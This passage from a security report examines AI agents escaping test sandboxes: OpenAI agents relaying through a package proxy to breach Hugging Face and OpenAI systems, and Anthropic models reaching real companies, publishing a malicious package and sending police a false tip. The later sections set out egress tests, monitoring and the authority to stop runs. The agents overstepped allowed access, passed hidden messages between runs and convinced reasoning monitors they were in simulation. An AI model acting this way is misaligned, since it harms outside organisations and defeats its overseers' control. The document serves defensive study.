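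OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's investigation began on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended, with a 12:03 UTC alert about unusual identity requests by Artifactory's cloud roles. A check on the sandboxes' direct connections would have found little, because they were allowed to connect to Artifactory whether the agent was downloading a library or using Artifactory as a relay.

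By then, agents in other test runs were attacking OpenAI's own research network from Artifactory. They used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, gained root on a cluster node and became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster. Much of the escalation happened in the roughly five and a half hours between the alert and 17:37, when responders began to stop the tests.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and this overlap connected the two investigations. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. They first denied all outbound traffic from the research containers and later removed Artifactory from that environment. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

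The only customer content the agents accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets that appeared to be related to the tests. They also took company source code and credentials. The damage could have been far greater, because the agents had administrator access to production systems.

### Which controls held

| Control | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's firewall on the sandboxes | Held | It refused a direct connection from an agent with root on the VM |
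| OpenAI's package proxy | Failed | It forwarded requests from May, and agents took it over in June and again in July |
| Separation between OpenAI's test runs | Failed | Agents exchanged messages and credentials through the proxy |
| OpenAI's fixes of 5–6 July | Held for less than two days | Agents found other flaws in the same software |
| OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July | Worked, but the response fell short | Responders found the misuse, but the tests continued or resumed |
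| Modal's isolation between customers | Held | Agents controlled one customer's container, not the platform |
| Hugging Face's dataset processing | Failed | Uploaded files exposed secrets and ran commands |
| Limits on Hugging Face's node credentials | Held | The cluster refused requests for secrets |
| Separation between Hugging Face's clusters | Failed | One tool's secret gave access to others |
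| Admission to Hugging Face's VPN | Failed | One reusable key enrolled 181 machines |
| Hugging Face's published software | No tampering found | Agents proposed a code change, but nobody merged it |

The controls that worked as configured were mostly narrow, such as a firewall rule and the permissions of a single role, and agents bypassed each of them through something with wider access. A stronger firewall on the sandboxes would not have stopped them, which is a reason to map which systems can reach which others before strengthening individual controls.

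### OpenAI's network changes

OpenAI's new design treats indirect internet access as a breach of the network boundary. Technical controls now block high-risk or untrusted workloads from reaching the internet, directly or transitively. These workloads can get web content only from a service that supplies cached copies, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads may fetch live pages through the same service if OpenAI approves each case.

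High-risk code must also run in VM-based sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster's infrastructure. An agent that defeats the sandbox's rules is then still restricted by the cluster's. The second layer helps against transitive reach only if it also covers the supporting services. In July, a second firewall around the sandboxes would have had to permit Artifactory, just as the first did.

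OpenAI has added controls meant to prevent a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network boundary. Agents with stolen cloud credentials showed the need for such controls on 19 July, when they created public load balancers, which distribute incoming connections among servers. The load balancers may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet.

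OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still contact. The cached web service now deserves the closest attention because it has taken over part of Artifactory's position in the graph. In May, its predecessor, WebCache, passed on requests that created repositories and a working proxy on another company's platform. A service that returns only stored pages cannot do this, but one that fetches live pages needs limits on request methods, destinations, and where its host can connect if an agent takes it over.

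### Hardening a package proxy

GitLab recommends four measures for services of this kind. The incident provides some evidence about each.

The first is to block every function that a program installing packages does not need, such as administration, configuration and the renewal of access tokens. OpenAI blocked some of these functions on 5 and 6 July, but agents could still create folders, which no installer needs to do. An allowlist that permits only download requests is safer than a blocklist of functions with known flaws. However, the July relay used the function that fetches packages from remote registries, which a package proxy needs in order to work.

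GitLab's second measure, letting the proxy connect only to the registries it serves, would therefore have helped more. Artifactory then could not have reached the bug tracker or the container at Modal, whatever flaw the agents found. It might still have reached Hugging Face, if OpenAI used Artifactory to download models from there. Like the agent host's rules, this limit has to be enforced outside the machine it restricts.

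A permitted registry can also deliver an attack to the proxy. On 13 July, agents uploaded a malicious package to an outside storage account and made Artifactory fetch it. A flaw in how Artifactory processed the package then let them run code on the server. In a separate attack, agents replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload used the replacement, but this seems to have been luck, since the cache would have supplied it to any that requested the trusted image.

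Monitoring, the third measure, is easier for a package proxy than for most servers because normal use is uniform. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for packages that do not exist, and any request for an administration function. OpenAI's alerts show that detection is not enough unless someone has the authority to disconnect the proxy in response to an alert, even if this interrupts a test.

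GitLab advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can contact as if it faced the internet. This means installing security updates quickly, requiring every client to log in and not trusting clients based on their network position. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), JFrog warns in its release notes that attackers could combine several of the flaws into a critical attack if the customer had turned on anonymous access, which is off by default in Artifactory. OpenAI's timeline includes successful anonymous requests, which suggests that its server allowed them. Updates alone would not have helped, because several of the flaws were zero-days, which the software's maker did not yet know about.

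Two further measures follow from the message board. Each run should have its own read-only credential, so that agents cannot leave files for one another and an administrator can revoke one run's access without stopping the rest. The server should hide each run's requests from other runs, because agents can use them to pass messages even if none can upload a file. OpenAI describes agents doing this in the text of web addresses that appeared on a shared index page.

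In the example network, the company could split the mirror's work between two machines. An importer, which the agent VM cannot contact, would download and check approved packages, then copy them to the server at 10.20.8.10, which would have no outbound access. An agent that took over that server could not use it to reach another network, so the company would no longer depend on the mirror's software being free of flaws. However, a malicious package could still get past the importer's checks, and developers would have to wait for new libraries.

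### New capability or ordinary misdesign

OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and later a "warning shot". The strongest evidence for this is that the agents found a series of previously unknown flaws. GitLab notes that the proxy is closed-source, so the agents could not read its code. When OpenAI blocked one route, the agents found another within two days. They also shared what they learned, so later runs could continue where earlier ones had stopped.

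Other analysts see familiar mistakes behind the attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not. Akamai breaks the attack into seven steps, including reading credentials from the metadata endpoint and joining the VPN with a stolen key, and considers each a long-established technique.

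Each company favours an explanation that suits its interests. OpenAI's network design looks less at fault if the models were extraordinary, while Akamai sells defences against familiar techniques. Akamai is largely right about Hugging Face's internal network, where broadly scoped secrets and a reusable key enabled most of the damage once agents could run code on a worker. But it understates the first step by describing it as exploiting a permitted network path, since few human intruders would find several unknown flaws in one commercial product in a few weeks.

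The two readings are compatible for network design. The open proxy was an ordinary mistake that organisations could tolerate because few attackers would use an unknown flaw on an internal package server. Agents that can find such flaws during routine work remove that protection. OpenAI now advises organisations not to assume that any single control, which includes a permitted service, is fully robust.

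### The argument for full disconnection

A stricter conclusion is that agents of this kind should have no network access at all. SecureLayer7, a security company, points out that OpenAI never called its environment "air-gapped", meaning disconnected from other networks. Without the package proxy, there would have been no relay.

Using only private addresses does not disconnect a sandbox. In GitLab's analysis, Abeles argues that a private network alone would not have stopped the escape, because the sandbox already had no internet route and the service misused in the escape was inside the trusted network. Disconnection has to cover internal services as well as the internet.

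Installing packages is a weak reason to keep a network connection. Microsoft's *Registry Proxy and Air-Gapped Installs* recommends prebuilt bundles for automated software builds with no egress, and preinstalling libraries in an agent's image serves the same purpose. The model's output is a harder problem, since something has to carry commands into the sandbox and results out. Even a VM with no network card needs a channel to a program on the underlying machine, so one connection remains, and an agent could attack the program at the other end. But that program can be far simpler than Artifactory, and it doesn't need internet access.

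Disconnecting a sandbox can also make agents probe harder. The trouble in May began with tasks that needed files the agents could not reach, and OpenAI found that its models were especially likely to search for weaknesses when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. This is a reason to check that each task can be done inside the sandbox before disconnecting it, but not a good reason to leave a connection open, because those agents also had a route out.

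The case for disconnecting agents from the network is strong in tests of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, because such tests seldom need live data and these agents are the most likely to compromise a permitted service. OpenAI does not go that far and lets some high-risk workloads use its cached web service. Many ordinary coding agents need current documentation, outside APIs or a company's own systems, and would be much less useful without them. It is better to give these agents a short list of permitted services, none of which can open connections that the agent itself would be denied.

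## Checking that the restrictions are in force

An administrator writes an egress policy, a program installs it at an enforcement point, and the enforcement point blocks forbidden connections. A mistake at any of these steps can leave the agent with more access than the policy permits. In the example network, the company wrote a security group with one outbound rule, for the egress proxy. Someone could attach that group to the wrong VM, or attach it to the right VM but forget to remove the default group. AWS combines the permissions of all a machine's groups, so the default group would still give the agent full access. The written policy would look the same whether or not anyone had made these mistakes, so the company has to test it by attempting a forbidden connection from the agent host.

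### Labels without rules

In Amazon's service for training coding agents, a training job could label a sandbox as having no outbound access, but the label did not block traffic by itself. The software that creates the sandboxes had to install the firewall rules, and only a patched version did so. In a live check, Yan and colleagues found that all six sandboxes with this label could reach the internet. An audit that only listed labels would have counted all six as isolated.

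The software now refuses the label unless it also installs the rules, which add less than two seconds to a sandbox's creation.

The outbound rules still don't cover every sandbox. Two of the four production campaigns, with about 293,000 of the 3.1 million sandboxes, ran before the team added the rules. The current templates for software-engineering jobs turn them on, but a sandbox created without the rules can reach the internet and the cloud metadata endpoint. It would be safer to apply them to every job by default and require an explicit request to remove them.

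### Failing open and failing closed

A control fails closed if it blocks traffic when it cannot function, and fails open if it lets the traffic through. Sandman's outbound rules fail closed, while GitLab's sandbox for agents can fail open.

GitLab runs its agents, which it calls flows, as jobs on build machines. GitLab says that by default they can reach only the customer's GitLab instance. A sandboxing program called SRT, included in GitLab's standard image, enforces this limit. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, no network restrictions apply if a customer's own image lacks SRT or if SRT can't create the sandbox, so the agent has whatever access the build machine has. When SRT can't create the sandbox, the job prints a warning that it has insufficient privileges and is "running command directly".

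This fallback makes sense for an ordinary software build, where a missing sandbox is a poor reason to stop work. It is a bad default for an agent that reads untrusted text, because nobody has a reason to read the log of a job that finishes successfully. Customers who build their own images should confirm that a flow cannot reach an unlisted site before they rely on the documented default. They should repeat the test when the image or the build machine's privileges change.

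### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

The restriction in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests existed only in the prompts, which told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines were online because of the earlier-mentioned misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular, and neither company knew this.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. The task in each was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text.

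| Model | What it reached | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with the same name as the fictional target, including credentials and a production database | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The public Python registry, where it published a malicious package; 15 systems that installed the package; a security company's database | July |
| An internal research model | About 9,000 scanned targets, and one company's application, which it broke into | July |
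| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Other organisations' systems, after it could not abort its task | August |

The earliest of the first three incidents was in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. The fourth was in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations then known, and neither had detected the activity.

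The first search relied on an AI agent and missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these while collecting material for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found no other case as severe. Attempting a single connection before each test would have taken far less work, and Anthropic agrees that checking the access paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

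The statement in the prompt may also have done harm, because some of the models treated real systems as part of the exercise partly because Anthropic had told them they were offline. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to write such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment, which may be false. This is sensible, but a model's caution can't replace a closed network. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

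The cases that Anthropic disclosed in October had a different cause. The models misused web access that their tasks involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms they should not have, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used URL shorteners to evade limits in a fetch tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, though Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

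Detection was slow again. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide, and that Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September. The police system marked the tip as spam, but the department called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it establishes that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, it has also moved some public evaluations offline or dropped them. When Anthropic tested its new blocking tools, they stopped every reported case. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence that the tools would stop kinds of misuse that nobody has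 reported yet.

### A startup test

Yan and colleagues added a startup test to Amazon's service after the production campaigns. Before a sandbox grades an agent's work, a program inside it checks eight settings, including outbound access, memory limit and time zone, and compares the results with what the job declared. The program can't verify a setting the job didn't declare.

A sandbox's network setting affects security and can also cause work to be graded incorrectly. Yan and colleagues ran 500 known correct solutions under different conditions, and 15 received different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outbound access.

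Before training, the team also confirms that each task's tests pass a correct solution and fail an empty one. The check rejected two tasks because the empty solution passed. A network test likewise needs both connections that should succeed and connections that should fail. If every connection is supposed to fail, a broken network cable or a crashed test program will make the host appear secure.

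The following test would suit the agent VM in the example network if the company runs on AWS, has filtered DNS and has turned off the VM's metadata endpoint.

| Attempt from the agent VM | Right result | Likely fault if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata endpoint, 169.254.169.254 | No settings or credentials | The endpoint is still on |
| Metadata endpoint, fd00:ec2::254 | No settings or credentials | Someone blocked only the IPv4 address |
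| A test server at a private address | No connection | The VM has an extra outbound rule |
| A test server on the internet, by IPv4 and IPv6, without the proxy | No connection | The VM has an extra outbound rule, or one for IPv4 only |
| DNS lookup of an outside name | No address | The DNS filter is missing or lacks its final blocking rule |
| An unlisted site, through the proxy | Refused | The proxy is in audit mode or has a broad rule |
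| The package mirror, through the proxy | Success | The network, the proxy or the test itself is broken |

The private test server should accept connections from any internal machine. The database at 10.20.12.30 would be a poor target because its own inbound rules refuse the agent VM, so an attempt to reach it would fail even if somebody had removed the VM's outbound restrictions.

The company should also own the internet server and the domain in the DNS test. Each lookup should use a new random name, because a resolver can answer a repeated lookup from its cache. If the name reaches the company's DNS server, data can leave by that route, even if the VM never receives an answer. Checking only the VM's side would miss this.

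A controller outside the VM runs the test in five steps.

1. It creates the VM and applies the final network rules, but does not yet supply the task or any secrets.
2. It starts the test program under the agent's user account, inside the same container the agent will use. An administrator's account may be subject to different rules.
3. The program makes the attempts in parallel, with a limit of a few seconds for each, because a firewall often drops packets silently.
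4. It sends the results to the controller.
5. The controller supplies the task only if every result is right. It treats a missing report as a failure and shuts down the VM.

The controller can reasonably retry a failed connection to the package mirror, because a brief fault could explain the failure. It should never retry a forbidden connection that succeeded, because one success proves that a path exists. If a second attempt failed, that would show only that the path is intermittent.

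If a task begins with a setup stage that has broader access, the controller has to run the test after it switches to the tighter policy, or it will test the setup rules instead. Anthropic asks its outside partners to verify their isolation before every evaluation, not just when they first build the environment.

### Gaps that a startup test leaves

A startup test tries only a sample of destinations, and a VM that can't reach one public server may still be able to reach another. Administrators should therefore also compare the installed rules with the written policy, line by line or with a program. This comparison can reveal an unwanted rule that the test did not exercise. The test is still needed because a rule can be correct and have no effect.

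The result can also go out of date if somebody loosens a rule an hour later to fix an unrelated problem. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for the controller to repeat the test many times.

The controller should run the test on every machine where the agent is expected to execute code, including any other machines it is supposed to log in to. Anthropic's models reached the internet "from within or while interacting with" Irregular's environment, and the misconfigured machines were ones that the models accessed as part of the exercise.

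Even then, the test checks only whether the host can reach a destination directly, so it would have missed the relay through OpenAI's package proxy. It also cannot detect misuse of a permitted site, such as the false police tip, or show whether an agent with root access could remove the rules afterwards.

Finding some of these gaps requires thinking like an attacker. Anthropic recommends that its partners have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. The model should be told to stop and report if it succeeds, people should supervise it closely, and the sandbox should have no internet access and ideally sit inside a second one. A brief failed attempt is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, because a test suite may run thousands of times. Testers also need to repeat the exercise with each new model, since a more capable one may succeed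 where its predecessor failed.

### Signs of trouble during a run

Monitoring checks the restrictions after the startup test. On a host with a default-deny policy, the most serious event is a successful connection to a destination the policy does not permit, because it means enforcement has failed. Cloud providers can record the address, port and size of each connection, and a program can compare these records with the allowlist. The records should go to a system the agent cannot change.

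Denied connections are harder to interpret because they also occur during ordinary work, as *Permission Denied* showed with coding agents. Their destinations are more informative than their number. A refused request for a documentation site probably means the allowlist is too short, but a refused attempt to reach a metadata endpoint or internal database, or to bypass the proxy, deserves an immediate alert.

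A blocked request can be an early warning. According to the security company Elastic, the agents that attacked Hugging Face first tried to make its dataset software request a cloud metadata address, but a URL allowlist blocked them. They then successfully read local files instead. An alert on the blocked request might have given Hugging Face some notice, although defenders would have had to act before the agents found they could read those files.

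A port sweep shows up as attempts to reach many ports or addresses in a short time. The coding agent in the example has only one legitimate destination at the network level, the proxy, so even a small sweep stands out. The internal Anthropic model's scan of about 9,000 targets would have been easy to see in any record of connections.

Unusual traffic volumes can reveal data leaving through a permitted service. The example VM regularly sends source code to the model API in its prompts, so an alert there needs a threshold based on normal use. The VM should send almost nothing to the documentation site. Volume alerts will miss a stolen password because it is too short to noticeably change the total. Elastic also has a rule that detects an AI tool encoding data or splitting it into pieces just before using the network.

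Use of stolen credentials is recorded in the cloud provider's logs, not on the agent host. Requests made with a VM's role normally come from that VM's network. Elastic's rules flag a single access token used from several addresses, and a VM's role used from a network belonging to an unfamiliar organisation. These rules work even if the theft went unnoticed, but they cannot detect an agent that misuses the credentials from its own VM.

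Elastic advises against exempting an approved agent's processes from alerts, since an attacker who manipulates the agent acts through those processes. It suggests quieting alerts for routine events, such as repeated package installations on build machines, while keeping those for credentials and unusual destinations. The advice is sound, but Elastic sells the detection software and based its analysis on public accounts of the attack. It replayed the intrusion with mock data, so it has no measured rates of detection or false alarms.

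Logs also help an organisation find out whether anyone exploited a flaw before it was discovered. Amazon's sandbox service once accepted commands from unrelated pods. It kept no logs of the requests, so Yan and colleagues cannot establish whether anyone took advantage of this.

Some monitors use a language model to read an agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its past incidents and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation persuaded them too. Such claims don't affect a rule that compares addresses with an allowlist. Anthropic's separate live monitor, which looks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access, caught the incidents reliably.

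### False alarms and the authority to stop a run

An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, and in June OpenAI's staff let a flagged test run continue.

Frequent false alarms make such decisions more likely. In its reviews of training environments, Anthropic found that automated checks flagged tasks that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Reviewers of network alerts should likewise have to record the harmless cause of an alert before closing it.

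OpenAI and Anthropic have since chosen different automatic responses. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new tools are designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the activity automatically if the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's live monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and then alerts a person.

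OpenAI's approach loses less work to false alarms, and it fixes the main fault in June because the run no longer continues by default when people are unsure. But half an hour is a long time in some attacks. The malicious Python package from Anthropic's test was online for only about an hour, and the Azure credential theft described earlier took 86 seconds. Anthropic's approach is faster, but a mistaken alert could destroy many hours of an agent's progress. Immediately pausing the VM and cutting off its network would avoid much of that loss, since a person could resume the run after a false alarm.

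The company in the example could sort alerts by how often they have a harmless explanation. Four events should cut off the VM's network immediately: a successful connection outside the policy, a request to the metadata endpoint, a port sweep, and use of the VM's credentials from another network. A coding agent's work in this network involves none of these. The startup test produces some of the same signals, so the monitor has to recognise the test's scheduled attempts by their time and destination. Repeated blocked connections to ordinary public sites, or a moderately large upload to the model API, can wait for a person to review them.

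Whoever is on call needs the authority to stop any run, and the services it depends on, without asking the team that owns the run. That team has deadlines and can usually offer an innocent explanation for its agent's behaviour, which may be wrong. The team should be able to argue for a restart, but someone outside it should decide, and the host should pass the startup test again before the run restarts.
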